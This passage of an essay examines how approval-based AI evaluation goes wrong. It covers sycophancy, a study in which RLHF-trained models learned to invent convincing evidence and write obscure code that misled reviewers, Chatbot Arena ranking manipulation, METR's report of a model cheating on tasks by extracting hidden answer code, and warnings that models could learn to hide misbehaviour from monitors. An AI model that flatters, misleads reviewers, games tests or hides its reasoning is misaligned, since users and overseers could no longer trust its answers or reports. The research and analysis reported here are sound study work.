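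By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. Behavioural problems can now block a release even if they are hard to measure and user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy to the process, and said it would give more weight to experts' hands-on testing and let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes target the fifth premise, because they give someone the power to act on evidence other than approval. The plan in the first account to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing, because some people will be satisfied for years with a system that flatters them.

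More recent figures suggest that the problem persists in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the software developer Willison, used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people sought advice. The classifier checked, for example, whether Claude held its position when challenged and whether its praise matched the merit of an idea. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

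These figures come from the model's developer and an automated judge. They can't show whether sycophancy has fallen since 2025, because nobody measured GPT-4o in the same way. The variation between topics is still useful to know, because a release test that reported only the 9% average would leave out a rate four times as high in one area.

### Wrong answers that reviewers approved

People who rate a chatbot may simply enjoy being flattered. But reviewers who are trying to find the truth, and earn more when they do, can also be misled. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with tasks that had known answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

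In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a program. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with a reward model built either from people's verdicts on similar arguments or from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs, so they imitated a human reviewer. Their reviewers usually tried a few simple tests on each program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

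Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that reviewers approved |
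|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, reviewers ended up wrong more often than if they had picked between the two answers at random.

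Readers used their full three minutes before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to keep its arguments consistent. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end, which was easy to catch. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that reviewers struggled to read, so they relied on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a reviewer tried.

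Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the training method was otherwise the same. It also suggests that when the correct answer can be established at greater expense, a programme can reduce the problem by paying for fewer but more thorough verdicts and training on those.

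The experiment has limits. The models were much weaker than current ones, the reviewers had little time, and the programming reward only crudely imitated a human reviewer. With more time, reviewers would probably have caught some of the errors. But the people whose verdicts trained the reading model in the first row had no time limit, and that model still learned to mislead reviewers who had one. An organisation therefore can't assume that careful training labels will protect users who read answers in a hurry.

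### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Selecting systems by reviewers' votes can make approval a less reliable measure of quality, even if nobody trains on the votes. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can enter a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the votes produce a Bradley–Terry ranking. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a strong reason to seek one.

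*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the version they preferred. Meta tested at least 27 before it released Llama 4. If a company keeps the version with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, because that version was probably also lucky.

To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

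LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also objected to a claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

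Both sides can be right about the noise. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve that error. So luck can raise a new model several places at its launch, when it gets the most attention, and the effect can then fade as more votes arrive. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

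Private testing also lets a company choose the version that voters like best. LMArena argued that this is good because it helps companies find their best models, which is true if the voters' favourite really is the best. But if voters prefer long, confident or flattering answers, testing 27 versions helps a company find the one that exploits this most, and its lead won't shrink as votes accumulate. Willison made a similar complaint about LMArena's first reply, arguing that publishing only the chosen version's score encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful information about the other versions.

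Singh and colleagues also found a sign of over-optimisation in training. When they increased the share of the site's data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure performance on the site itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but Goodhart's law would predict a large gain on the target and little elsewhere.

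Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### When the votes themselves are dishonest

The voters in these cases gave their real opinions, but later work has examined dishonest voting. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank.

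*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 votes: voting dishonestly, choosing questions that suit one model, and entering extra models that hurt its rivals. Each could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and together they could raise a model by up to 45. The largest gains required many votes, but a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2% of the total. Companies that test a robot or chatbot with their own paid reviewers are less exposed, because the manipulation depends on outsiders voting, choosing questions or submitting models.

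A close ranking can change without any cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two of about 57,000 votes was enough to put a different model first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so first place meant very little. A ranking based on expert reviewers and carefully written questions was harder to change.

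A site that guards against fraud, for example by limiting how often one person can vote, can still reward sycophancy, because people may honestly vote for flattering answers.

### How far this applies to robots

Atreya and colleagues thought that developers were less likely to over-optimise for RoboArena while policies were still weak, which is an argument against the fourth premise. If a robot arm fails most of its tasks, the easiest way to win more comparisons is probably to complete more of them.

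Comparing weak policies doesn't ensure that success decides the votes. If two policies each succeed in 10% of attempts, independently of each other, exactly one of them succeeds in 18% of comparisons. In another 81%, both fail, and the reviewer has to judge by partial progress or style. If each succeeds 90% of the time, exactly one still succeeds in 18% of comparisons, but both succeed in 81%. When both fail, the reviewer can often prefer the policy that got closer to the goal. When both succeed, the reviewer may have only speed and apparent confidence to go on, and several RoboArena reviewers already preferred the more decisive policy.

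The simulated grasp is a stronger counterexample because that policy was also weak. Being weak therefore does little to stop a policy from misleading reviewers when they judge from one camera and training rewards their approval. A weak policy is less likely to mislead them in a ranking like RoboArena, where the reviewer stands beside the robot and can see that the gripper is empty.

The slowness of real trials makes it harder to game robot rankings by testing many versions of a policy and keeping the highest scorer. A company that wanted to try 27 versions, with 100 comparisons each, would need 2,700 real comparisons. At the rate that RoboColosseum collected them, this would occupy its whole network of robots for about 19 days. With automated judges and generated videos, a company could test thousands of versions overnight and keep the one that the judge overrates most. Organisations that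 use these tools to select policies should confirm the winner's score with new trials on a real robot, because the winning score will usually be too high.

### Three scores for one model

Sometimes the evidence is clear, but the result still depends on what the evaluators agree to count. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

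The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
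|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap is so wide because the success rate depends heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the cheated tasks are excluded. The longest tasks influence the estimate most, and METR had no data for several of them once it excluded the cheating.

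Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, shows what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success includes the model's skill at finding holes in the test. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved honestly, which seems unlikely. METR considered none of the three resulting values robust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR said that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

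Robot programmes also need rules for which attempts pass. If a robot arm gets a mug into a slot by tipping the rack, one reviewer may pass the attempt and another may fail it. The programme's staff should decide whether such attempts pass before they see the results, or they could choose the rule that favours their own policy.

METR also warned that if developers aim for a low rate of detected cheating, models could learn to avoid detection. It found this model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to hide it. It therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would have created an incentive for the model to hide its intentions there.

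### Flawed tests among the hardest problems

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that many companies used to measure progress. A model must fix a fault in existing software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular solution. In one case, the tests accepted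 only programs containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the problem descriptions.

This doesn't mean that most of the benchmark was flawed. The 82 problems are about 16% of the full set, and OpenAI found so many among the 138 because it had selected those by failure. Good models solve the sound problems and leave the impossible ones, so flaws make up a growing share of what remains. Suppose 50 of 500 problems are impossible because of bad tests:

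| Share of sound problems solved | Sound problems left | Flawed problems left | Share of remaining problems that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 270 | 50 | 16% |
| 80% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 96% | 18 | 50 | 74% |

Every row has the same number of bad tests, but by the last row, a developer who studies the model's failures is mostly studying mistakes in the tests.

Near the top of the scale on SWE-bench Verified, remembering answers raised scores more than better programming did, so further gains became suspicious. If all 82 flawed problems had been impossible, a model that hadn't seen the answers couldn't have scored above about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to notes from a later release of the software. OpenAI found that every leading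 model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problems, so the models had seen at least some of them in training.

The audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient let wrong answers pass, so they would mostly be among the other 362 problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken problems, while engineers working in groups of five found 249. The agents and engineers differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of problems and the agents in 4.1%.

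Human verdicts on robots can go wrong in the same way. If reviewers catch every real failure but also wrongly fail 2% of good placements, their mistakes make up 7% of the recorded failures when the mug arm fails 20% of the time. That share rises to 66% once the arm fails just 1% of the time. If the engineers keep retraining the arm on its recorded failures at that point, they will mostly teach it to avoid good placements. As the arm improves, they need to check each recorded failure against better evidence before training on it.
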